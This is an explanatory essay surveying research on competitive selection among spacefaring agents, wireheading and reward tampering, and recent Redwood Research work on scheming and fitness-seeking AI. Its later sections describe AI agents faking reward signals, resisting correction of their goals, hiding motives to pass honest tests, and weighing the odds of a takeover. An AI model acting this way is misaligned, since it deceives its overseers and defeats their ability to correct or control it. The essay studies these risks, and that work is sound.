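The result depends heavily on the number of stops. Suppose one lineage spends an extra year at each star on something it values. If it travels 1,000 light years in hops of ten, it makes a hundred stops and arrives a century late, after others have taken everything. With a single hop, it would be only a year late. *Space races* makes this objection to Hanson's model, in which many short hops give selection many generations in which to act. The paper instead relies on long-range settlement with few generations, so competition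 within a civilisation might lead to different strategies.

Hanson also says little about slower colonists with different preferences, who might follow the first wave and live on resources it had no time to use. The prediction of waste is therefore strongest for the first wave. What happens behind it could depend on whether the colonists kept their original aims during the journey.

### Changing the rules of the contest

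Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, which could change what selection favours. It could tax outsourcing to modules and use the money to support conscious minds that do things for their own sake. Banning outsourcing would be inefficient if modules did many jobs better than whole minds. Other kinds of agents could still exist, and might be useful, as long as they didn't crowd out the conscious minds.

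Private generosity would probably not be enough. A million people might want such minds to exist in the far future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference, so each may spend the money on something else. Richer and more ruthless agents might also steal from these minds or get governments to pass unfair laws against them.

A single country could adopt Bostrom's tax, but it would produce less than its rivals and might lose out to them. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals. A singleton has no outside rivals, so it can't lose out in this way. It could be a democracy, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. Hutter also sees exceptions to his prediction in a world that removes violators quickly, perhaps through a powerful world government, and in a world with only a single inhabitant from the start.

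A limit on multiplication has to arrive in time, because a population that doubles every ten days would double more than 36 times during a year's delay. The problem may be worse in space. In an email discussion of his model in March 1998, Hanson wrote that the effort needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the main wave rises roughly exponentially with their lead. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he therefore expects the character of future colonists to depend on how well our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

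Bostrom suggests that a singleton could avoid the chase by giving every colonist a basic desire to obey its laws, including one requiring all descendants to have the same desire. It could delay most colonisation until it knew how to do this reliably. But it would need to be very confident in the method, since a single disloyal colony might escape and multiply.

Sotala expects attempts to build a singleton to fail, though he gives no detailed reasons. Bostrom himself warns that an attempt might succeed and produce worldwide, permanent oppression. Today, people can flee a bad government for a neighbouring country, and its rivals may outlast it, but a singleton would have no neighbours or rivals.

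A world government is one of Assadi's three ways to stop competition from deciding the future. Separate powers might also make agreements they could enforce, or defence might become so much easier than attack that each could ignore its rivals. If nothing else would work, the chance that competition decides is at least the chance that all three fail. For example, if each has a 60% chance of failing given that the ones before it failed, the chance that all three fail is about 22% (0.6³). Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures, but someone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident that at least one of the three will come about.

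### Making exact copies

Selection acts on differences between copies, so perfect copying might stop it. DNA picks up errors in every generation, but software can check each copy against the original before running it. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. Designers could also encrypt a machine's instructions so that almost any random change would break the machine instead of producing a working variant. Assadi adds that an AI whose goals had drifted could go back to an earlier saved version.

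But agents also change after they are copied, as they learn, gain new abilities and meet new ideas. Modules that are safe on their own could also behave unexpectedly when combined. Bostrom suggests that an agent could try an upgrade while a trusted copy of its earlier self stayed in charge, with the power to undo it. This might catch sudden changes, but it would be harder to use against gradual ones. Bostrom thinks a society that prevented all change would be undesirable because it would have to ban experiments and personal growth.

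Exact copying also leaves existing differences in place. The two lineages in the example never mutate, and A still takes over. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to spread further, and he sees no ethical way to remove such people.

Making fast copiers rarer at the start postpones the problem only a little. If A started at one in a trillion instead of one in a hundred, and both lineages could somehow keep growing, it would draw level after about twelve years instead of two, because A doubles relative to the other lineage every 110 days.

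### Waiting until the race is over

B may do better to grow as fast as its rival. Suppose B takes 11 days to double only because it spends some of its resources on music. If it gave up music for now, it could double every 10 days and keep its 99% share. Once there was nothing left to compete for, it could spend that whole share on music.

The argument applies to any aim that can be postponed. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to acquire territory, and to stop rivals from taking it, as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Competition therefore favours patience rather than selfishness. Suppose two investors both earn 5% a year, and one spends a fifth of these earnings on immediate pleasures while the other reinvests everything. After 500 years, the one who spends has less than 1% as much as the other. Similarly, people who care only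 about their own near future would lose influence to people who care about the distant future, whether those people want to help others or make them suffer.

Animals can't use this strategy because they don't plan thousands of years ahead. Humans plan ahead a little, but they can't reliably copy their aims into their children, and charitable foundations have to hire new staff whose values differ from the founder's. Agents that could plan far ahead and copy their aims exactly would avoid both problems. Even if exact copying couldn't remove every rival, it would still help by keeping the agents' aims intact while they waited.

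The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this reply in a 2025 talk. The reply's central premise is what the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption". This is the assumption that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, since they can copy their rivals' strategies. A utilitarian who wants happy minds and an AI that wants paper clips could expand in the same way, and would differ only in what they eventually did with the resources.

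An aim may need very little room on a spacecraft that already carries star maps, factory designs and a mind able to use them, but even a tiny handicap matters in a long enough race. Suppose two civilisations ten light years apart start expanding on the same day, each at a constant speed, and every star belongs to whoever reaches it first. If the slower one travels at a fraction *k* of the other's speed, it gets a sphere with a radius of 10*k*/(1 − *k*²) light years.

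| How much slower it is | Radius of the sphere it gets |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 500 light years |
| One part in a million | 5 million light years |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light years |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years |

The universe is expanding, so galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light years away are already out of reach. A civilisation with a handicap of one part in a trillion would therefore get almost half of everything accessible, and luck would matter more than the handicap. With a handicap of 1%, it wouldn't get most of its own galaxy.

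Whether patient agents can hold out thus depends on how much their aims disadvantage them during the race. A stored instruction to create happy people later might be almost no disadvantage. A refusal to harm others, a wish to think carefully before acting or a duty to relieve suffering now could be a much greater one, and none of these can wait until the race is over. Conscious agents would also face a difficulty if unconscious machines were faster, because they would have to send those machines in their place and trust them to create conscious minds at the end.

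Hanson's 2021 essay *On Evolved Values* gives a general version of this problem. Someone might make the colour purple more common for a while. But if purple doesn't help that person's other traits reproduce, and those traits are losing ground to rivals, purple will eventually decline with them. An aim that doesn't help agents multiply can survive only if it doesn't slow the multiplication of the agents that hold it.

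Some rivals could have an advantage that a patient agent can't copy. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", which want only to expand and consume resources as quickly as possible. They might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. If a utilitarian or the paper-clip maker did the same, it would have no galaxies left to fill with happy people or turn into paper clips. Those two could agree to slow down, because both would gain from it. Locusts have no reason to accept such a deal, because they want to burn resources quickly.

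A civilisation able to send spacecraft to other galaxies would probably want them to return or build something it valued, so few people would choose to fund locusts. But a single reckless founder, or one colony whose aims had changed, might be enough to produce them if burning resources really did make them faster.

Patient agents also have to stop waiting at some point and pursue their aims. If a star is much easier to defend than to take, they could start soon after they arrive. If attack is easier, they may have to spend their resources on weapons for as long as they have rivals. One reader of Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so expects that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. These numbers are guesses, since nobody has fought such a war. The same reader thinks serious safeguards would be necessary if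 attack has the advantage, so even patient agents might then need the kind of common rules that Bostrom wants a singleton to enforce.

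## Would an agent able to change its own reward stop doing anything else?

Competition can keep agents active, because rivals replace any that stop. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues that only competition can do this. He expects a human-designed superintelligence without competitors to find a way to change its goal to one that needs no work, and to do nothing from then on.

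An agent that changed its own reward and then stopped doing anything else would be an extreme case of wireheading, or acting directly on one's own reward or pleasure mechanism instead of doing what it was meant to reward. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s, described in Yampolskiy's (2014) survey of the subject, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*. James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into a reward area of rats' brains and let the rats press a lever to stimulate it. The rats pressed without rest and crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever. They lost interest in food, water and sleep, and died early.

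### The sliding-block puzzle

Menezes contrasts designed systems with evolved ones. Nobody writes down a goal for an evolved creature. Its kind either persists or dies out, and evolution has tuned hunger, loneliness and boredom as rough guides to help it persist. A designed system has an explicit utility function, such as the score in a game. Either this function or the means of reading it has to be in the agent's own program, where a clever enough agent could change it, although people tend to picture the function as part of the outside world, like a referee.

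His example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three grid. The agent tries to put the tiles in order by sliding them into the gap. After *n* steps, its score is 100 − *n* if the tiles are in order and −*n* if they aren't. From the starting position it can finish in two steps, so the best possible score is 98.

If the agent can also rewrite its scoring rule so that every arrangement scores infinity, no sequence of moves can score higher. Menezes therefore concludes that the agent will rewrite the rule and leave the tiles where they are.

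Menezes thinks safeguards would only delay this, because a superintelligence could by definition get past anything people had devised, perhaps by editing its own program or talking somebody else into doing it. He also concludes, paradoxically, that better safeguards make a designed superintelligence more dangerous. While it can't rewrite its goal, it keeps pursuing that goal with superhuman skill, and might turn the solar system into paper clips. It might also start an evolutionary process of its own, and he thinks nobody could control superintelligences that evolved to persist.

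### Which rule scores the rewrite?

The 98 comes from the agent's current rule and the infinity from the rule it would have after the rewrite, but the agent has to choose using its current rule. Under that rule, rewriting scores −1 because it takes one step and leaves the puzzle unsolved. Even if the agent rewrote the rule and then made the two correct moves, it would score only 97, and after the rewrite it would have no reason to make them. The agent therefore leaves the rule unchanged and solves the puzzle.

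By the same reasoning, the agent has grounds to protect its goal from other people. Suppose an engineer is about to install the infinity rule, which would leave the agent with a score of −1. The agent would do better to stop the engineer and then solve the puzzle, even if stopping the engineer took up to 98 extra steps, because its score would still be at least 0.

Yampolskiy quotes several versions of this argument. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so if he knows what the pill does, he refuses it. Omohundro imagines a chess machine that keeps count of its wins in memory. It could raise the count directly, but it would foresee that if it spent its time doing that, it would win fewer games. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives a mathematical version, in which an agent that modifies itself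 only when it expects a strict improvement by its present standards never changes its utility function.

### Three ways to value the future

A program might still make the comparison that Menezes describes if its designers built it that way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, separate three designs:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future situation with whatever utility function it will have by then.
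- An *ignorant* agent uses its present function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now even if it changes itself.
- A *realistic* agent uses its present function and also foresees how the change would alter its behaviour.

In their model, an agent can modify itself while it acts, so a rewrite need not use up a step. Applied to the sliding-block puzzle, the three designs give these scores:

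| Agent | Expected score if it keeps its rule | Expected score if it rewrites the rule during its first move | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 98 | Infinity | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 98 | 98 | Either |
| Realistic | 98 | −1 | Keeps the rule |

Everitt and colleagues get this result without relying on infinity. They limit utility to between 0 and 1 per step, and the hedonistic agent's best choice is to switch to a utility function that always returns 1. If it values each step at 0.9 times the one before, the switch gives it a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, the highest possible. Menezes is therefore right about hedonistic agents but wrong to generalise to all designed agents.

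Ignorant agents are dangerous in a different way, because they can damage themselves without expecting any loss. A robot that doesn't realise its thinking depends on its circuits has no reason to keep them dry. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan for its original goal, every version it turns itself into will also act optimally for that goal. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had shown only that one optimal plan leaves the goal alone, whereas this theorem covers every optimal plan.

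The proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. Yampolskiy objects that Gandhi would not know what was in a pill he found lying around. He argues that even an agent that judged 99% of its modifications correctly would go astray almost at once if it made trillions of decisions a second. This exaggerates the problem, since most decisions don't involve changing a goal, but errors do build up. At 99% accuracy, an agent has only about a 37% chance of getting through a hundred risky modifications without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). To have a 99% chance of getting through a million, its error rate could be no higher than about one in a hundred million.

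The foresight that keeps a realistic agent from wireheading also makes it harder for its designers to fix. The agent will resist their attempts to correct a mistake in its original goal. If they meant it to refine its goal as it learned, it may modify itself to stop learning, because any refinement is a loss when judged by its present goal.

### Wanting the outcome or wanting the signal

Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote that their theorem doesn't rule out an agent tampering with what it sees. They imagine an AI that plays chess by typing moves into a program, which sends back a reward. Because of a bug, the AI can also type a command that permanently sets its own utility to the maximum. A realistic agent wouldn't use the command, because it would play worse afterwards. But it could still alter the chess program to send a high reward for lost games.

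Whether it would do this depends on what its goal is about. Suppose a scoreboard shows the result of the tile puzzle, and the agent wants the number on the board to be as high as possible. Solving the puzzle makes the board show 98, but breaking into the board might make it show a million. The agent's existing goal therefore favours cheating, with no need to change the goal. The agent would also protect that goal as stubbornly as another agent might protect the goal of putting the tiles in the right order.

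An agent that values outcomes wants the world to be a certain way and uses its score as evidence of whether it is, while an agent that values the signal wants the score itself. Yampolskiy notes that counterfeiters treat money in this second way, and students who break into a school's computers to change their grades treat grades the same way.

Hibbard's remedy is to define an agent's utility in terms of its model of the outside world. He argues that people avoid drugs that distort their judgement because they understand that the drugs don't change the world. An agent built this way would see that breaking into the scoreboard doesn't move any tiles. The drawback, he says, is that no simple formula can express such a goal. The designers would need the agent to recognise ordered tiles, or happy people, within a model it had learned for itself.

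### AIXI and drugs

Much of the theory of signal-seeking agents starts from AIXI, Hutter's formal ideal of an agent that maximises reward. At each step, AIXI acts and receives an observation and a reward. It treats every computer program that could have produced everything it has seen so far as a possible description of its world, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, up to some limit on how far ahead it looks.

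Suppose that only two programs fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.5 for pressing a green button and nothing for a red one, while the longer program predicts nothing for green and 1 for red. The expected reward is 0.44 for green and 0.11 for red, so AIXI would press green if it were maximizing only the next reward. If it looks further ahead, it also takes into account what it would learn from each press.

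Hutter considers AIXI the most intelligent agent possible, by a measure that averages performance over all computable environments. No computer can run it, because the calculation never finishes, but he expects competition to push software minds towards it as far as their computing power allows. He therefore thinks its behaviour may indicate what minds near a singularity would do.

Hutter argues informally that AIXI would probably not take drugs, in the sense of hacking its own reward system, because it would die and so collect little reward in the long run. This argument applies only to drugs that would kill it. Suppose that ordinary life gives AIXI a reward of 0.6 a day for 10,000 days, or 6,000 in total. AIXI would refuse a drug that gives it 1 a day but kills it after 100 days, because the total would be only 100. It would take a harmless drug that gives it 1 a day, because the total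 over 10,000 days would be 10,000.

Hutter's other answers fit this reading. He thinks AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He also thinks it would probably kill itself if its upbringing had convinced it that it would go to heaven, meaning maximal reward forever. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference article, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Yudkowsky and Hutter may disagree less than they appear to, since Hutter's reason applies only to tampering that would kill the agent.

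### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined harmless tampering. They gave several idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change anything the agent is about to observe. At first, the box passes everything on unaltered.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
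|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Fakes them |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict what it will observe | Replaces the world with something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To learn as much as possible | Avoids constant use |

The knowledge-seeker holds out because the box can only show it what it has programmed the box to show, which teaches it nothing new.

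The reinforcement-learning agent, the type that includes AIXI, can choose to try the box without being sure that it exists. Let *p* be the probability that it does and *r* the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent would get without using it. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Ignoring it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world that has no box. So trying the box is better once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time it is 91% sure.

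These agents are immortal, so they lose nothing by deceiving themselves. Ring and Orseau then let the world overwrite an agent's code. They argue that the reinforcement-learning agent would now behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because it can fake its reward and still use its other senses to watch for danger. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to fake everything they observe, so they can't see threats while deceiving themselves. A goal-seeker might therefore try to make itself safe first, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

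Ring and Orseau show that an agent able to change its own reward would behave like a pure survival agent, but only for a simplified case in which the agent either stays itself or becomes a "simpleton" that gets no reward. They recommend a knowledge-seeking agent as the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would be hard to fool, but its wish to learn would give it no reason to protect people, and it might want to experiment on them.

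### Would a signal-seeker sit still?

An early AI program did behave as Menezes predicts. Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko in the late 1970s to make discoveries in many fields, and allowed it to change its own rules. Yampolskiy quotes Lenat's account of leaving it to run overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then met the new standard by doing nothing. Lenat fixed this by putting the scoring code where Eurisko couldn't edit it. But Eurisko didn't model the possibility that someone might switch it off, so we can't infer from it what an agent that could plan for this would do.

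In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden gives broader reasons to worry that an advanced mind would become passive. Good's feedback loop requires each mind to want to build a better one, and Boyden sees no guarantee that this desire would grow with intelligence. A very advanced mind might reflect that even the sun won't last forever, see no point in building a smarter machine, and spend the rest of its time on video games. It might see too many options to choose between. Or something that imitates the satisfaction it was seeking might take over its motivation, as drugs and even email do to people.

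Boyden calls the result a "societal fixed point". In mathematics, a fixed point is a value that an operation leaves unchanged. If we start with 100 and keep squaring, the numbers grow ever faster, as intelligence does in Good's argument. If we instead keep taking square roots, we get 10, 3.2, 1.8, 1.3 and so on, approaching 1, which is its own square root. A society might similarly settle into watching videos forever, with each generation inventing better entertainment and having less effect on the world. Boyden therefore wants designers to find ways to make motivation grow with intelligence.

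He describes a real possibility, but an agent can lose interest in its original task and still have something to defend. Much depends on whether being switched off would reduce its reward. Menezes's rewritten rule assigns infinite reward to every situation, including one in which the agent no longer exists, so the agent would have no reason to stop its owners from unplugging it.

An agent that adds up the rewards it receives over time is different, because it receives none after it is switched off. Suppose it has set its reward to the maximum of 1 a day, and there is a 1% chance each day that its owners will shut it down. It can expect about 100 more days of reward, or about a million if it could reduce the daily chance to one in a million. Everitt and colleagues say that a hedonistic agent could care only about survival or not care about it at all, and they leave the exact conditions open.

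### A number that the agent can't trace

Ten years after his informal answer about drugs, Hutter and two colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from reward can't distinguish the reward from what it is meant to represent. When people send the agent a large reward because they like something it has done, it may conclude that they liked sending the reward, and nothing it observes can prove this wrong.

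In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1, and a camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI can form two theories about its reward. The distal theory is that the reward is the number on the box, and the proximal theory is that it is the number the camera sees. Both theories fit everything that has happened so far.

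The AI can test the two theories by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the reward is 1, the distal theory is wrong. From then on, the AI has a strong reason to keep a 1 in front of the camera and no reason to improve the world.

One piece of paper wouldn't be enough, because someone might remove it or a comet might hit the building. Suppose the AI expects a million years of full reward with a probability of 0.999999. Raising that to 0.9999999 would add about 0.9 years of expected reward (1,000,000 × 0.0000009). The gain is tiny, but the AI, unlike people, would see no reason to save the energy and materials it takes. Cohen therefore expects the AI to use all available resources to protect its reward, if it could take control of them. He and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably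 be incompatible with human survival.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at forming theories about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands when information is worth having.
3. It isn't strongly biased towards the distal theory from the start.
4. It can test the theories at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of its reward, then it can probably find a way.
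6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

### Where the argument could fail

Critics of the first assumption doubt that a reward-trained agent would think about reward at all. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, so it might produce an agent that likes winning at chess and never thinks about the reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to work out what brings reward and then pursue that.

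This reply shows that a very capable agent must be able to track reward, but not that reward is what the agent ultimately wants. People also use the score to work out what an unfamiliar game is about, and few would hack the console to raise it. If an agent treats reward as a clue to some other goal, it learns from the piece of paper only that the clue is unreliable. Whether training produces this kind of agent or one that wants reward itself is an empirical question, and some trained models do appear to seek reward.

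Cohen doesn't think the second assumption has to hold, since he has designed an agent that violates it. He and his colleagues also discuss agents that care only about the near future, avoid risk or imitate people, though they have concerns about each. An agent that maximizes only its next five rewards would gain little from a long effort to secure the camera. But people will want AI for long-term projects, and Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce agents that make long-term plans.

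Whether the third assumption holds depends on what the agent has to know for its task. For a chess program, the distal theory is that it gets a reward for winning. The proximal theory is that the reward depends on the recorded result, and stating it requires describing a planet, a computer and the part of the computer's memory that holds the record. If that takes 1,000 extra bits, an agent that weighs theories as AIXI does will consider the proximal theory 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely and never test it. An agent that runs a business already has to know about computers and cameras, so the proximal theory might take only ten extra bits to describe. The agent would then consider it about a thousand times less likely, and a test that takes little effort could easily be worthwhile at those odds.

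Designers might try to teach the agent that the camera isn't what matters by holding up false numbers during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the agent could adjust the proximal theory to fit, by supposing that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough such complications might make the theory too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to investigate this.

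The fourth assumption also fails for a chess program, which has perhaps twenty legal moves and no obvious way to use them to investigate its own computer. The assumption is much more plausible for an agent that can send emails and hire people.

One of the interviewers objected that an AI would presumably hack itself first, since that is surely easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that if the AI's goal is about what the camera sees, changing its own code doesn't help. If its goal is about a number in its memory, setting that number to the maximum would work only until somebody noticed and shut the AI down, perhaps the next day. Once its reward was secure, the AI would also have good reason not to tamper with its own machinery, much as people don't operate on their own brains.

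The interviewer wasn't persuaded, and he may well be right about less capable agents. An impatient or careless AI would take the easy reward, and its owners would find out. But its behavior would be weak evidence about more capable agents, because one that looked far enough ahead would keep working normally until it could tamper safely.

This also weakens Menezes's paradox about safeguards. He thinks an AI that rewrote its own reward would eventually become harmless, so blocking the rewrite prolongs the danger. But an agent that values outcomes doesn't want to rewrite its reward, and making the rewrite easy wouldn't stop that agent. An agent that wants the largest total reward over time might make the rewrite and then treat anyone able to undo it as a threat. Leaving the rewrite unguarded would help only with agents that don't care what happens to them afterwards.

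### People who could edit their own pleasure

Humans seem to value both outcomes and reward signals. Many take drugs, and doctors have put electrodes into people's brains, as researchers have done with rats. But the philosopher Robert Nozick expected people to see reasons to refuse a hypothetical "experience machine" that could replace ordinary life with a more pleasant simulation.

Yampolskiy attributes differences in people's willingness to wirehead to how committed they are to their goals. He thinks people's goals are largely arbitrary, so for someone with no strong aim, wireheading is as reasonable as anything else. People devoted to a cause, such as Gandhi or Mother Teresa, are less likely to wirehead, while people who have just achieved a great ambition or lost a child are more likely to. He cites research linking intelligence to experimenting with drugs, but trying a drug is very different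 from giving up everything else for it. His explanation is also nearly circular if refusing to wirehead is the sign of a strong commitment.

Humans today also have Hutter's reason to hold back, because drugs can ruin their health and kill them. An emulation could increase its pleasure without harming a body, and could save a backup first, so it would need some other reason to refuse, such as caring about people outside the computer.

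An agent that gave itself more pleasure would not necessarily become idle. Yampolskiy quotes an anonymous essay which suggests that wireheads might be more active than other people, because pleasure and motivation are closely linked. The effect depends on how they edit their rewards. Suppose someone values a day of rest at 0.2 and a day of work at 0.7. If they set both values to 11, they have no reason to choose work over rest. If they instead add 10 to each, rest is worth 10.2 and work 10.7, so they still prefer work by 0.5.

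Adding the same amount to every day changes how people treat danger. Suppose a day's work carries a 1% risk of death, and dying would mean losing another 100 days of rest, each worth 0.2. The expected loss is 0.2 (1% of 100 × 0.2), so the job is worth doing. If they add 10 to the value of every day, the expected loss rises to 10.2, and they stay at home. People who made every day wonderful might keep all their old interests and still become extremely cautious.

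If some people chose constant bliss, others would probably carry on as before. Yampolskiy likewise expects machines that wirehead to stagnate while the rest keep improving themselves. He notes that this safeguard disappears with a singleton. If the only power in the world lost its motivation, no rival would exist to replace it, and Boyden's fixed point could last for as long as the machines kept running.

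## What do the AI systems trained so far pursue?

The agents in these arguments are idealised. Either somebody wrote down their goals, or the theory assumed that they wanted reward. Modern AI systems acquire their goals through training instead of having them written down. Developers train a large neural network to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. What the system pursues depends on which tendencies this process happened to strengthen.

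### How training selects motives

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the "behavioural selection model". They treat an AI's decisions as the combined effect of many patterns of computation in the network, each of which favours certain actions in certain situations. The model predicts that the most influential patterns will tend to be those whose favoured actions caused training to strengthen them. A motive is a pattern that favours actions that seem likely to bring about a particular result, which could be anything from long-term power to a closing bracket after every opening one.

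Their main example is an AI that learns to write code. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes, plus a score from a second AI that rates the code. Mallen and Shlegeris draw the process as a graph of causes and effects, which in simplified form is

actions → tests passed and rating → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results.

Deployment is the period when the AI does real work for the company or its customers. To see how well a motive fits training, we find its target on the graph and ask whether an AI pursuing that target would also increase its own influence in deployment.

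Suppose the AI wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can raise that number only by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive, because passing tests also raises the real reward. If the AI learns to edit the log file directly, the number goes up but the real reward doesn't, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. The same motive can therefore help a weak AI earn real reward but keep a more capable one from earning it.

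Flawed tests create a more serious problem. Suppose there are ten tests worth one point each, a rating worth up to five points, and a mistake in one test that makes it reject the correct answer. An AI that simply writes good code gets 9 + 5 = 14. One that also slips in the wrong answer for the faulty test gets 15, if the rater doesn't notice. Three kinds of motive could lead to the higher score:

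| Motive | Why it leads to the wrong answer | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | The AI wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected | Keeps doing whatever seems likely to be rewarded |
| Scheming | The AI wants something later, such as long-term power, and needs good scores to be deployed | Takes power when it safely can |
| A mixture of habits | The AI has learned to match expected outputs, please raters and so on | Continues the habits, whether or not they are useful |

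A *fitness-seeker* is an AI system that aims at whatever gets its behaviour reinforced, selected or deployed. During training it may act exactly like a schemer or a bundle of habits, so developers can't tell from the score which of the three they have made.

Schemers are favoured by the number of different long-term goals that would lead to scheming, though training doesn't pick goals at random. But a schemer has to keep working out that a good score serves its plan. That reasoning never changes what the schemer does in training, so it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. Habits are quicker than either, but they fail on unfamiliar tasks, where an AI that can work out what earns reward will do better. If developers use only a few types of reward, though, one habit for each might be enough.

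The motives developers intend could also survive, even though they don't earn the highest score. Models often finish training without trying a trick that would have raised their score, and their behaviour stays closer to the human text they first learned from.

### Wanting reward, reinforcement or deployment

Mallen's *Fitness-Seekers*, published by Redwood Research in January 2026, extends the usual worry about reward-seeking AI. An AI could pursue a high reward for its current task, but it could also try to get training to reinforce its current action, or try to be the system that does the work in deployment. All three aims are simple and would earn high scores.

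The first two are often impossible to tell apart. Reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its "return", which is the sum of the rewards that follow it:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + ...

Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ the next one, and *γ* a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. If a task ends with a single reward and *γ* is 1, every action has the same return, so an AI that wants return behaves like one that wants reward. The two can behave differently when training credits different actions differently. An AI that cares only about reinforcing its current action might be safer, because taking over the world requires more than one action. Mallen finds this only somewhat reassuring, because such an AI could still coordinate its actions if the last ones got the others reinforced, which would be very easy for an AI that controlled its own rewards.

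An AI that wants to be deployed is more worrying than one that seeks reward. Developers could try to expose a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer it a high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed-off setting. The reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy it. An AI that wants deployment would refuse in order to hide its motives, as would a schemer. The test also works only if the AI believes the offer.

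This makes it risky for developers to keep retraining until nothing looks wrong. Suppose half of the AIs a company might produce have the intended motives, 45% want reward and 5% want deployment. All of the first group pass a check, along with a tenth of the second and nine-tenths of the third. Among the AIs that pass, the share with the intended motives rises to 85%. But the share that wants deployment also rises, from 5% to about 8%, and further checks of the same kind would remove few of them.

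### Aims that are cheap to satisfy

An AI that seeks reward would not necessarily work against people. If it wants a high score, its developers could easily give it one. They could even satisfy an AI that wants training to reinforce its behaviour, by doing this to a copy that nobody deploys. An AI that wants control over a company's most important work would be much harder to satisfy, as would one that wants reward only as a route to long-term power.

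Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such aims to hunger. Evolution made people care strongly about food, but well-fed people rarely steal it. The essay also considers a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer as long as the trainer controls the food, but becomes less obedient when it is out of sight or finds a spilled bag of biscuits. An AI doing research that nobody can fully check is in a similar position, and might do better work if it weren't worried about its score.

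Suppose that an AI can get 99% of what it wants by cooperating, is 90% sure that its developers will keep their promises, and would get nothing from a failed takeover. Attempting a takeover is then better for it only if the chance of success is above about 89% (0.99 × 0.9). If cooperation gave it only half of what it wanted, the threshold would be 45%. According to the essay, this probably wouldn't restrain a vastly superhuman AI, which could be almost certain of winning.

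The developers also need to know what the AI wants. The essay describes two trials in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told about the plan and offered a choice of payments. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity in one trial and chose nothing in the other. Its denials could be true, or it could have learned that admitting to preferences looks bad.

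### How a small aim could grow

An aim that is easy to satisfy at the start of deployment may become harder to satisfy later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that "reward" may not mean anything once training is over. If an AI that has always sought reward finds clear evidence that nobody is calculating one, it could act as though it were still in training or fall back on its other motives. It could also start to think about what it really wants, with unpredictable results.

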